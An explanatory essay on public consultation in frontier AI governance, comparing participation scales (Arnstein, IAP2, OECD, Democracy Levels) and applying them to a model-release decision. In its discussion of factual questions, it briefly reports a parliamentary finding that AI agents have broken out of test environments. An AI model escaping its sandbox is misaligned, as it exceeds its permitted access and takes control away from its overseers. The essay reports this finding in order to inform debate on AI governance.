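# Public Consultation on Advanced AI: Levels of Involvement, Tokenism and Consultation Fatigue

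## What is a public consultation, and which decisions about advanced AI could it inform?

In a public consultation, a body such as a ministry, regulator or company publishes a proposal or a list of questions, asks the public to respond, and then makes the decision itself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that sets standards for public administration, says in its *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* that the organiser should also supply the relevant information and report back on the outcome. Public bodies consult in this way on many subjects, including local taxes and medicines. In the past few years, governments, international bodies and AI companies have begun to consult the public on artificial intelligence.

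Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called developers, train and release these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier AI can perform many tasks, whereas a conventional tool performs one specific task. This breadth complicates consultation, because the question of how to govern one model also involves cyberattacks, schoolwork, medical advice and jobs, and different people have something to contribute on each.

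### Who takes part

The most common form of public consultation is the open call, which anyone may answer in writing or through an online form before a deadline. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK medicines regulator, ran one on whether pharmacies should sell a hormone replacement therapy without a prescription. More than 1,000 members of the public gave their views, according to the MHRA's *Reflections on the shared commitment to public involvement* (2023). The organiser of an open call does not select the respondents, so it hears from people who learned of the call and cared enough to respond. *What you told us* reports that when the MHRA asked people about its own work, 277 respondents described themselves as patients, 91 as healthcare professionals and 18 as industry, and many chose more than one category.

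A stakeholder is an organisation or person with a defined interest in the decision. For example, a trade association takes part as a stakeholder when it sends the MHRA its members' cost figures in response to proposed new fees. A citizen takes part as a member of the public. The OECD uses "citizen" for anyone who lives in the place concerned, regardless of nationality. It acknowledges that the distinction between stakeholders and citizens can be unclear. A patient who also works in a hospital could answer the MHRA in either capacity.

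A citizens' panel is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror a population. They hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are included in this category. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, names two American exercises of this general type, the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI.

These forms do not determine how much influence participants will have, which practitioners grade on a separate five-level scale. Public consultation also differs from expert advice, in which officials choose people for their knowledge. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports an example of expert advice from autumn 2026, when California governor Gavin Newsom convened four experts who proposed independent audits, state safety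 standards and a power for state officials to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system.

### Who decides, and who has to ask

Developers still make most of the decisions about a frontier model, including whether to train it, how to test it and when to release it. Parliamentary hearings in Britain showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The House of Commons committee wants a separate statutory regulator with the power to delay or prohibit a release.

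AI law is further along in the American states than at the federal level. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, reports that the federal administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards and that several bills in Congress have yet to become law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027.

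Few of these bodies have to consult the public. English law has no general common law duty to consult the people a measure may affect, as Lord Reed said in the Supreme Court's 2014 *Moseley* judgment (quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Fairness and the Common Law Duty to Consult*). Judges do find such a duty in particular circumstances, as part of public authorities' general duty to act fairly, but the same commentary notes that the judges in *Moseley* differed over how far it reaches. More often, a statute creates the duty. In *Moseley*, the Local Government Finance Act 1992 required Haringey, a London council, to consult residents on its draft scheme for council tax relief (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2014). In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to take public comments on most new rules, and the EU treaties require the European Commission to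 consult the parties concerned.

All of these duties fall on public authorities, while Parliament and Congress invite evidence by custom. Developers have no comparable general duty, and the state laws that Tam describes require them to disclose information to the public but not to consult it. Developers therefore have the most control over frontier AI and the most legal freedom to decide alone. The Commons committee observes that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Even an exemplary British consultation could therefore bind only British authorities.

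### Values, facts and trade-offs

What the public can usefully say depends on the question, and questions about frontier AI come in three kinds.

Questions of value concern which risks are acceptable. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, in October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No laboratory test can determine whether that second threshold should be five, 50 or 500 people. The choice depends on how much harm a society is willing to risk for the technology's benefits, and an engineer at Anthropic has no better claim to make that judgement than a nurse does.

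Questions of fact concern what a model can do, such as whether an AI agent can break out of its test environment. The Commons committee records that agents have done so. Answering these questions means testing the model or investigating an incident, which takes access and skill, so responses to an open call would not help. Experts are often unsure too. Burnham told MPs that AISI believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Anyone who asks the public about acceptable risk therefore has to describe risks whose size specialists still dispute.

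Trade-offs, such as how much delay a safeguard is worth, combine the two. Anthropic made this judgment for itself in November 2026, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and its work on aligning the model with human values. On the downside of delay, Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports the company's account that leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to twelve months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down but rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. Someone else with the same facts might have chosen six months or no delay at all, but they would still need those facts, including an estimate of how much the six weeks would improve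 safety.

The public is best placed to answer questions of value. Rose, an advocate whose career in technology companies includes Meta's own public engagement programme, proposes that the public set the values and priorities and that experts work out the technical means. Most real decisions don't divide so neatly. The 50-person threshold, for example, involves a value judgement, but it also relies on testers to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable". The core of the argument still holds, because expertise in machine learning gives no one special authority to decide how much danger other people should bear.

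The public can also deal with trade-offs, given time and resources to learn. The OECD lists "navigating trade-offs and setting priorities" among the problems that suit citizen participation, and it cites a body of research in which ordinary people coped with complex subjects under those conditions. A citizens' panel meets them far better than an online form does. Members of the public are also the experts on how a decision affects their own lives. A translator, for example, knows how AI has changed the work she receives, but not whether the next model can help someone build a weapon.

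In its summary, the Commons committee instead leaves decisions about acceptable risk to the government, accountable to Parliament and "informed by our world leading research, innovation and academic institutions". That sentence does not mention the public. Research institutions are the right source for the facts, but they have no special standing on the value judgement of how much risk is acceptable.

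### What officials want and what respondents expect

Even a well-chosen question can go wrong if officials and respondents disagree about what an answer is for. Colson and Geeson (2017) looked into this in *Better consultations, better evidence*, a small study for the MHRA, the British government's medicines regulator, in a field far from AI. They asked why officials were receiving large volumes of responses that they found difficult to use. They carried out 22 structured interviews: eleven with civil servants (seven policy officials, three economists and a communications specialist), one with a contractor who had processed an especially large set of responses on EU tobacco legislation, and ten with people who had answered consultations (five from companies, three from trade associations and two patient advocates).

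The officials saw a consultation as a way to gather evidence. They wanted to know what effect a proposal would have and how the respondent had worked that out, with sources, calculations and, where appropriate, raw data. One response with new evidence could count for more than a hundred objections without any. Respondents often saw a consultation as a democratic exercise in which those affected could have their say, and some treated it like a petition. They also tended to believe that who said something mattered more than what was said, whereas the officials reported nearly the opposite.

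The way officials handle responses widens the gap. A member of the policy team or a contractor reads each response and logs it in a table with a two- or three-line summary, and most policy leads then work from the summary. When a campaign group has supplied a standard text, some teams read it once and count the copies, but the count does not affect the policy. Drafting and clearing the government's reply leaves less time to consider what people wrote, and several officials worried that this made the published replies bland. Respondents saw proposals that looked unchanged and summaries so general that their own points were missing. More often than not, they saw consultations as a tick-box exercise, and some wondered whether anyone read their answers.

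This can lead to accusations of tokenism, meaning involvement that appears to offer influence without a real chance of it, even when nobody has acted in bad faith. Suppose 900 people write to oppose a new rule because they think it unfair, and one company sends figures showing that the rule will cost twice the official estimate. The officials check the figures, correct the estimate, adjust the rule and feel that the consultation has worked. Several of the civil servants Colson and Geeson interviewed gave examples of this kind of change. The 900 see a rule that is still unfair and a reply containing the phrase "a range of views", and they conclude that the exercise was a sham. They are more or less right about their own contributions, since an objection without evidence never had much chance of changing the outcome, and the officials should have said so at the start.

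Twenty-two interviews cannot establish how common tokenism is. The sample also leans towards organised interests. The non-governmental organisations approached were unable to take part, and two patient advocates are a poor substitute for the general public. Geeson, the agency's head of economics, commissioned the research herself to teach respondents to write more useful answers. If anything, that makes the study's criticism of officials more credible. It attributes the unusable responses largely to civil servants' failure to say clearly what they wanted and how they would use it.

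For frontier AI, the finding matters most on questions of value. Favouring responses that contain data and methodology works well when officials want to know what an audit would cost. When they ask which risks are acceptable, it excludes the judgements the public is best able to supply, because a response such as "I do not accept that risk" comes without data. Trade associations, whose responses the officials often rated the most useful, would easily meet the same standard.

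### Better decisions and legitimacy

Officials and respondents in the MHRA study each emphasised one of the two main reasons for consulting. Officials wanted better decisions, and respondents wanted decisions they could regard as legitimately made. The courts recognise both reasons. In *Moseley* the Supreme Court said that fair consultation tends to improve decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and tests it properly, and that it spares people a sense of injustice. It also identified a further purpose that reflects the democratic principle, as Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* sets out. The OECD draws a similar distinction between the instrumental benefits of participation, such as better policies and services, and the intrinsic ones, such as transparency and accountability.

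It is harder to establish that consultation builds trust than its advocates suggest. Rose cites Taiwan, where the former digital minister Audrey Tang credits new forms of public engagement with helping to raise trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Taiwan also changed its government in those years and came through the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so the figures don't show how much engagement contributed.

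The two reasons for consulting call for different participants. An authority that wants to know whether it could shut down a dangerous model in an emergency should ask engineers, auditors, and the hospitals and banks whose software runs on the model. This group doesn't need to be representative. If the authority wants people to accept the level of danger at which it would order a shutdown, it needs to consult a cross-section of the people who would be affected. Most of them have never answered a government consultation and would not see this one.

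## What levels of public involvement are there, and what does each one promise?

Once an authority knows whom it wants to hear from, it has to decide how much influence to offer them. People often list the options as inform, consult, partner and empower. This list condenses several longer scales, which differ on whether the options that offer the least influence are worth having.

### Arnstein's ladder

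The best-known scale dates from the late 1960s, when American federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods were supposed to involve the residents. Arnstein (1969) argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* that most of this involvement was a ritual. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution of power towards people excluded from politics and the economy. Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups and ranks programmes by how much power citizens have over the result.

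She called the bottom two rungs non-participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support. Members of a neighbourhood council might sign a proposal for a new service centre without learning that the centre would only refer people to the same agencies across town. In therapy, officials treat the participants as the problem. In one Pennsylvania case, a hospital doctor sent a seriously ill baby home, and the baby died that afternoon. The board of the local anti-poverty agency invited the father to child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital.

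The next three rungs are tokenism. Informing is one-way communication from officials to citizens, and it often comes too late to affect decisions. In Providence, Rhode Island, black residents pointed out that four of six planned playgrounds would go to the white half of the neighbourhood. An official replied with a technical account of land costs that most of the residents did not understand, and they endorsed the plan. Consultation also lets citizens respond, through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and hearings. At one meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and the other parts of a plan they had not helped write. Placation gives a few citizens seats on a board or committee, but officials keep the right to decide.

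Arnstein called the top three rungs citizen power. In a partnership, citizens and officials negotiate, share decisions and agree ground rules that neither side can change alone. Residents in Philadelphia won five of 11 seats on a policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and organisers. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant say. A residents' corporation in New Haven held 11 of the 21 seats on the city's planning board and received $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. Under citizen control, residents run the programme outright. No project in Model Cities, the scheme she discussed most, reached that rung, because city councils kept final approval.

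Arnstein chose her cases to illustrate the rungs, so they don't show how common each rung was. She estimated that only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities had shared power significantly, and that in all but one of those 15, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. She also predicted that big business would soon face the same demands.

### The IAP2 Spectrum and the OECD's scale

IAP2, the International Association for Public Participation, is a professional body for people who run such exercises. Its Spectrum fits on one page and has five levels. Each comes with a goal for the organiser and a promise to the public, which is what the organiser commits itself to:

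- Inform: the organiser gives people balanced and objective information about the problem and the options, and promises to keep them informed.
- Consult: the organiser asks for feedback on its analysis, options or decision. It promises to listen, to acknowledge concerns and to report how the feedback influenced the decision.
- Involve: the organiser works with people throughout, so that it consistently understands and considers their concerns. It promises that the options will directly reflect those concerns, and it reports back.
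- Collaborate: the organiser treats the public as a partner in every aspect of the decision, including drawing up the options and choosing the preferred one. It promises to build their advice into the decision "to the maximum extent possible".
- Empower: the public makes the final decision, and the organiser promises to implement it.

To keep its promise at the Consult level or above, an organiser needs to publish something like a reasoned reply that sets out what participants said, what the organiser accepted or rejected, and why.

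The OECD distinguishes three levels of involvement. Information is one-way, with the government publishing material or answering requests for it. Consultation is two-way, but on an issue the government has already defined. Engagement gives citizens and stakeholders the opportunity and resources to collaborate at every phase, including setting the agenda, although the government often still makes the final decision. The OECD has no separate level for decisions made by citizens, even though it recommends participatory budgeting, in which citizens can allocate public money directly.

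The three scales line up roughly as follows.

| IAP2 Spectrum | Arnstein's ladder | OECD | Who takes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | Manipulation, therapy (non-participation) | No equivalent | The organiser |
| Inform | Informing (tokenism) | Information | The organiser |
| Consult | Consultation (tokenism) | Consultation | The organiser |
| Involve | Placation (tokenism) | Engagement | The organiser |
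| Collaborate, or "partner" | Partnership (citizen power), or placation if the organiser can overrule | Engagement | Shared for Arnstein; usually the organiser for IAP2 and the OECD |
| Empower | Delegated power, citizen control (citizen power) | Engagement, where the authority gives up the decision | The public |

Arnstein and IAP2 mean different things by "partner". For Arnstein, partners share the decision under rules that the authority can't change alone. Under IAP2's Collaborate level, the organiser promises to follow the public's advice as far as possible, but the organiser decides what is possible. A ministry could therefore in good faith call an exercise a partnership that Arnstein would have classed as placation.

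### Is consultation always tokenism?

Arnstein classed informing and consultation as tokenism. IAP2 considers every level legitimate, depending on the goals, the time and resources available, and how much the decision concerns people. It considers the promise that goes with each level most important.

This disagreement is partly about what "consultation" means. Arnstein objected to consultation without any assurance that people's answers would be taken into account, and IAP2's version includes such an assurance. She also accepted that consulting people could be a legitimate step, and gave an example from Denver. Planners there assumed that residents needed consumer education classes because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions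 instead.

The rest of the disagreement is real and concerns who chooses the level. A regulator that promises only to publish its decisions, and does so, has kept its promise even though the public had no influence. This isn't tokenism, because the regulator never claimed to offer influence, but it may still be far too little involvement. One of IAP2's core values is a promise that the public's contribution will influence the decision. That fits awkwardly with IAP2's bottom level, where the organiser only informs the public and asks for no contribution.

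Bammer (2022), in *Stakeholder engagement*, attributes the difference to purpose: Arnstein wanted citizens to have more power, whereas IAP2 wants organisers to be clear about what they are offering and to do it well. A reader who had worked for an environmental regulator commented on the article that citizens sometimes don't want control, but want officials to do their job and resist vested interests. That is a fair defence of the lower levels when people trust the organiser, but a much weaker one when the organiser stands to gain from a low level, as a developer deciding on its own product does. Bammer also asks whether the people invited to take part need their own tool for telling a genuine invitation from a token one. Arnstein's ladder is still the closest they have to such a tool.

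### One release decision at five levels

The differences are easier to see in a single decision. Suppose a law requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing any model whose ability to break into computer systems exceeds a set level. When a developer applies, the regulator could allow a full release, limit the model to vetted security teams, delay the release while software makers fix the flaws the model can exploit, or refuse permission.

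If the regulator promises to inform the public, it must explain in plain language what the testers found, which options it considered and what it decided, but it does not have to hear anyone's views. The information has to be balanced, so the explanation must also include the case against the decision.

A regulator that promises to consult must publish a draft decision while the decision can still change, invite views and answer them. Suppose a hospital manager writes that she needs three months to secure her systems before an AI model is released. The regulator may still permit the release next week, but it has to acknowledge her point and report whether and how it affected the decision.

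To involve people, the regulator would talk to them before it had a draft and again as it developed the options. If patients and hospitals feared attacks on old equipment, at least one option would have to address that fear, for instance by giving hospitals protective tools before the general release. The regulator would then choose among the options by itself.

To collaborate, the regulator would draw up the options jointly with the participants and look for one that both sides prefer. It promises to adopt as much of their recommendation as it can. If they recommend a six-month delay, the regulator could cut it to six weeks without breaking that promise if the law allows no more, but not because the developer finds six months inconvenient. It should tell the participants about any such legal limit on the first day.

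To empower people, the regulator would have to carry out whatever they decided, even against the advice of its own testers. Most regulators would probably need new legislation to promise this. Organizing Engagement warns, in a guide on the Landscape Partnership website, that empowerment can also go wrong when experts withdraw from a decision that needs them. Splitting the decision would be more realistic. A citizens' panel could settle how much risk of a serious attack is acceptable, which is a question of values, and the regulator could apply that standard to each model and inform the public of the result. This is legitimate as long as the regulator says at the outset who decides which part.

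### What a single scale leaves out

Two exercises can make the same promise but differ greatly in who takes part and how. The regulator could hold an open call that draws 5,000 replies, mostly from software companies and AI enthusiasts, or it could choose 100 people by lottery to spend four weekends questioning the testers. Both are at the Consult level of the Spectrum, but they would produce very different advice.

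In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, the political scientist Fung (2006) proposed an alternative to Arnstein's ladder. He called the ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool, for two reasons. It combines a measure of how much influence people have with the judgment that more influence is better. It also predates a large body of work on choosing participants by lottery and on deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds.

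Fung's "democracy cube" has three dimensions. The first is who takes part, which ranges from expert officials, through paid representatives of organised interests and people selected at random, to the public at large. The second is how they communicate and decide. Participants may listen, state their preferences, develop them through learning and discussion, bargain, or deliberate towards an agreement. At the far end, specialists decide using their technical expertise. The third is authority, which comes closest to what Arnstein and IAP2 measure. At the lowest level, taking part only educates the participants. At higher levels, they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them or decide directly. In a typical public hearing, anyone may attend, a few people speak while most listen, and officials treat the result as advice.

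Fung argues that the best place in the cube depends on what has gone wrong. When officials have lost touch with public opinion, a well-informed discussion among a representative group can help even if the group has no formal power. When the problem is injustice, he argues that participants need authority over the decision, because powerful people who benefit from the existing arrangement typically ignore mere advice. Arnstein was writing about such cases, and the two largely agree on them. Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave residents this kind of authority when a new city government moved decisions about capital spending from the council to open popular assemblies. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%, but one city's figures can't show how much of this was due to the assemblies, because the party that created them also wanted to spend more on poor districts.

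The same reasoning applies to the release decision. An advisory panel could tell a regulator how much cyber risk the public would accept. But if the worry is that developers have too much influence over the regulator, adding another body that can only advise won't solve that problem.

Tritter and McCallum raise a related objection from health care in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (2006), drawing on evidence from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Canada. They argue that Arnstein's exclusive emphasis on power limits what services can do to involve their users and undermines the potential of the process. When power is the only measure, a patient who sits on the board always ranks above one who wants a clearer leaflet and a nurse who listens.

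Bammer confirms that Arnstein meant higher rungs to be better, and thinks this made sense in her setting. Bammer says the arrow of increasing impact on the IAP2 Spectrum misleads people into reading it the same way, which IAP2 rejects. Arnstein conceded that the real world might need 150 rungs. The best defence of a single scale is that, with one, organisers face the plain question of who decides, which they may prefer to leave vague. A researcher who commented on Bammer's article reported using the original ladder with thousands of people at public forums for more than twenty years, without any sign that it confused them. A cube with three axes would be hard to explain on a consultation's front page. It is sensible to use the scale to state what the public is promised, and to state separately who will take part and how they will discuss.

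### What users want from a new Spectrum

IAP2 is now revising the Spectrum, and its users have raised some of the same complaints. IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* (2025) reports that Canadian participants valued the Spectrum's clarity, simplicity and one-page format. They also wanted stronger promises to the public, a circle or gradient in place of the straight line, more attention to equity, Indigenous worldviews and relationships, and a companion guide with examples. They disliked some of the vocabulary, including "Consult" and "Empower", because they wanted language that centres the public's voice. It is hard to add all of this and keep the Spectrum to one page.

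IAP2 (2026) then ran an international survey, open until 17 June, on whether people could support its proposed replacements. JPW's *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates*, a blog post by a communications consultancy, reports that Inform may no longer count as engagement. That would move IAP2 closer to Arnstein. Organisers could still publish information, but could no longer call this participation.

### Scales made for AI

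Arnstein and IAP2 mainly had public authorities in mind. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, designed their "Democracy Levels" for companies as well, borrowing the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The levels describe which roles a "unilateral authority", such as a developer that can decide alone, has handed to a democratic process. *Democratic AI is Possible* defines this as a collective decision in which participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage, as in an election or a citizens' assembly. The paper's running example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI systems, while the table applies the levels to the release of a model with strong cyber capabilities.

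| Level | Role of the democratic process | A developer's release decision | Nearest IAP2 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Executives decide alone | Inform, at most |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when and on what the developer chooses | A panel recommends conditions, and executives interpret them | Consult, Involve or Collaborate |
| L2 | Produces a finished rule that applies by default | A panel writes the conditions, and the board can veto or amend them only by a procedure fixed in advance | A strict form of Collaborate |
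| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if feasible and within its remit | The panel's conditions bind the developer | Empower |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met | Any model above the cyber threshold triggers a binding panel | None |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Democratic bodies set the threshold and the rules for the panels | None |

This scale merges the Spectrum's lower levels and divides the top more finely. Much of what IAP2 distinguishes falls into L1, because the developer may interpret the results as it likes. The additions matter most for a company, because under the five IAP2 promises the organiser still chooses whether to hold an exercise and what to ask. A developer could empower the public to decide its chatbot's tone and never ask about release. L4 closes that gap by having the developer commit in advance to a trigger it doesn't control.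 L2 helps more modestly by making the grounds for a veto public beforehand, so outsiders can tell whether the developer has kept to them.

A high level doesn't make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 because its rulings on individual posts are binding, but note that it wasn't designed to represent the public. They rate Meta's Community Forums, which do aim to be representative, at only L1, even though two of the fourteen authors worked at Meta. They therefore assess the quality of the process separately, including who is represented, how well informed the participants are and whether they deliberate, which largely answers Fung's objection. They also warn against moving to higher levels too quickly, because a developer could bind itself to a bad decision.

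*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reworks the ladder for individuals. Drawing on interviews with twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers, it proposes three rungs: being informed, giving consent and having agency. Each rung depends on the one below. The scale suits a writer whose work ends up in training data, but it is less useful for a release decision, where millions of people share the risk and can't each consent or refuse. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) includes a four-tier model for AI in city planning.

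Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power over decisions like release is stronger when the burdens fall on outsiders, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Their examples include setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. They respond to the objection that governments should simply regulate by arguing that regulation is crucial but insufficient, since companies know more, move faster and operate across borders.

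That reply is only as reliable as the company's commitment. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish between committing to an outcome, privately or publicly, and being technically and legally able to bind oneself to it. If a chief executive announces that a citizens' panel will decide on the next release, the process is still L1 unless the company has also given the panel that power in a way the board can't reverse, through a contract or its articles of association.

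## What conditions must hold before asking the public is worthwhile?

A promise to the public is worth making only if the organiser can keep it. A ministry that has already decided, or has nobody free to read the replies, can't keep even the modest promise to consult. The OECD's conditions for when governments should involve the public overlap with those English judges have set for a fair consultation, but only the judges can enforce theirs.

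### When to go ahead, and how

The OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*, the main practical chapter of its 2022 guidelines, gives five conditions for involving citizens. There must be a problem they can help solve, and room for their advice to change the decision. Senior leaders must intend to take that advice into account. The organiser needs enough money, staff and technical capacity, and enough time to finish the exercise before it decides.

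If these five conditions don't hold, the OECD advises against involving citizens unless the law requires it, because a pointless exercise may disappoint them and damage their trust in government. An authority that can't take the public's views into account should only publish information. The conditions should still hold when participation is mandatory, but an authority can't cancel a legally required consultation just because it is short of staff. A legal duty to consult can therefore lead to the pointless exercises the guidelines warn against.

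For an organiser that goes ahead, the first of ten steps is to find a problem the public can help with, turn it into a precise question and choose the stage of the decision at which an answer would be useful. The second is to decide what it wants from people, such as ideas or technical advice, and tell them in advance what effect their input will have. The choice of format also creates expectations, and people who vote tend to assume that the winning option will be adopted. In 2016 a British research council invited the public to vote on a name for a £200 million polar ship. According to OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, "Boaty McBoatface" received 124,109 votes. The council chose the fifth-placed name, *RRS Sir David Attenborough*, which had 10,284, and gave the winning name to a small robot submersible.

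In step three, the organiser decides whom it needs and how to recruit them. Open calls tend to attract people who are older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. For a representative group, the OECD recommends a two-stage lottery. The organiser sends between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations at random, then selects from the people who accept so that the final group matches the population on characteristics such as age, gender and location. The organiser chooses a method in step four and considers digital tools only in step five. This order is deliberate, because officials are tempted to start with an online form, which looks cheap and quick. Digital tools don't save money when used well, and some people lack the access or skills to use them.

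Step six is to publicise the exercise in plain language, and step seven is to run it. A simple consultation might take a couple of months. For a citizens' panel, organisers need several months to win over decision-makers and stakeholders, about two months to recruit members, and several more for the members to learn and deliberate.

Step eight is to use what people contributed and report back to them, which organisers often neglect. The authority doesn't have to accept every recommendation, as long as it gives reasons and keeps to what it promised at the start. The OECD offers Barcelona as a model. In 2021, 99 randomly selected residents aged 16 to 29 spent five months discussing what the city could do for young people, and they made 22 recommendations. Less than two months later, the mayor met them to explain the next steps. The city then sent every participant a document accepting 18 recommendations,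 explaining that it was already carrying out two, and giving reasons for rejecting the other two. This example doesn't show whether the city carried out the 18, although a commission that included participants was set up to check.

Step nine is to evaluate the exercise, preferably using people who had no part in running it. Step ten is to make participation routine, through legislation and permanent expertise, so that officials don't have to start from nothing each time.

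### The nine principles

The OECD's *Ensuring quality of participation*, the next chapter of the guidelines, contains nine principles for judging an exercise:

- Purpose, also called "clarity and impact": the organiser defines the aim at the outset, ties it to a specific public problem and shows how the results will feed into the decision.
- Accountability: the organiser publicly commits itself to respond to recommendations or act on them, and then tells people how it used them.
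- Transparency: the organiser announces the exercise before it begins and publishes the design, materials and relevant data in good time. Afterwards it publishes its response and the evaluation.
- Inclusiveness and accessibility: any interested person can take part, and the organiser tries to involve under-represented groups, for example by paying participants or providing childcare.
- Integrity: the organiser has an honest intention and protects the exercise from private interests. It may appoint an oversight board or let a separate team run the process.
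- Privacy: the organiser obtains participants' consent before it collects or publishes their data, and follows data protection rules.
- Information: participants receive accurate, relevant and accessible evidence from a wide range of sources.
- Resources: the authority secures the necessary money, staff and technology, and trains its officials.
- Evaluation: participants assess the exercise anonymously and the organisers review it themselves. For longer exercises, an independent evaluator does so as well.

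The OECD drew these principles from existing lists of good practice, including those for participatory budgeting and citizen science. They reflect what experienced organisers recommend, not a comparison of exercises that met the principles with exercises that didn't, so it is unclear how much each principle contributes to a good result.

Some of the guidelines' principles are also hard to satisfy in a single exercise. Inclusiveness requires that anyone interested can take part and that the process reflects the diversity of the community. An open call lets anyone take part, and a lottery reflects the community's diversity, but neither does both. The guidelines suggest running several exercises in sequence, so that the results of one feed into the next.

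The principle of integrity raises a particular problem for AI companies. The OECD says private companies can use its methods too, but a developer that consults the public about its own product is one of the private interests the consultation needs protection from. The developer therefore has a stronger reason than most ministries to let someone independent run the consultation.

### Different conditions for citizens and stakeholders

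Citizens and stakeholders need different things from an organiser, and the OECD advises against treating them the same way. A trade association usually has staff who can respond, a clear interest in the outcome and experience of dealing with officials. It contributes expertise and can point to relevant studies. But it could gain too much influence, a risk the OECD's guidelines call policy capture.

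Members of the public typically have no time set aside for the subject, may have no personal stake in it, and often doubt that taking part will change anything. The organiser therefore has to give them time, information and a reason to come. An invitation from a senior figure helps, as does a clear explanation of how the results will affect the decision.

Suppose a ministry publishes a 60-page paper on the safety testing of AI models and allows eight weeks for comments. A developer can give the paper to its policy team, but a nurse has to read it after her shifts, so only the developer is likely to respond. The OECD acknowledges that comment periods favour established organisations for this reason.

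Officials sometimes object that members of the public only turn up to complain, which the OECD blames on the design of the exercise. It says a general request for comments mostly attracts people with an objection, while people given a specific task work constructively. The OECD cites no research for this claim, but the claim does make it harder for an organiser to blame the public for useless answers to a vague question.

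### What governments agreed to in 2017

The guidelines build on a more formal text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Open Government* (2017). It recommends that governments give all stakeholders, including individual citizens, fair opportunities to be informed and consulted, with adequate time and at minimal cost. It also recommends particular efforts to reach vulnerable and marginalised groups. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, but members that don't intend to follow such a text usually abstain when the OECD adopts it. According to the OECD, all its members now adhere to this one, along with Argentina, Brazil, Morocco, Romania and Tunisia.

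Under the same provision, governments should avoid duplication "to minimise consultation fatigue". The adopted text keeps this wording from the draft on which the OECD consulted the public in 2017, as quoted by Sillari (2018) in *Behavioural Insights in Consultation Design*. It doesn't define fatigue or specify how much overlap between consultations counts as duplication.

Other parts of the draft did change. As Sillari quotes it, the draft's definition of consultation did not require the government to give feedback on the outcome, but the adopted one does. The draft's definition of engagement also acknowledged a right to help set the government's agenda. The final version still lets people help set it, but no longer as a right.

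### The Gunning principles

In English law, the conditions for a fair consultation go back to the 1985 *Gunning* case. A judge quashed a decision by Brent, a London council, to close two schools because the council had not consulted properly, particularly with parents. The judge accepted four requirements proposed by a barrister, Stephen Sedley. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for them to allow intelligent consideration and response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes the decision.

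The Court of Appeal later endorsed these requirements, now known as the Gunning principles. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) notes that neither the Supreme Court nor its predecessor, the House of Lords, had approved them until *Moseley*, the case about council tax relief in Haringey.

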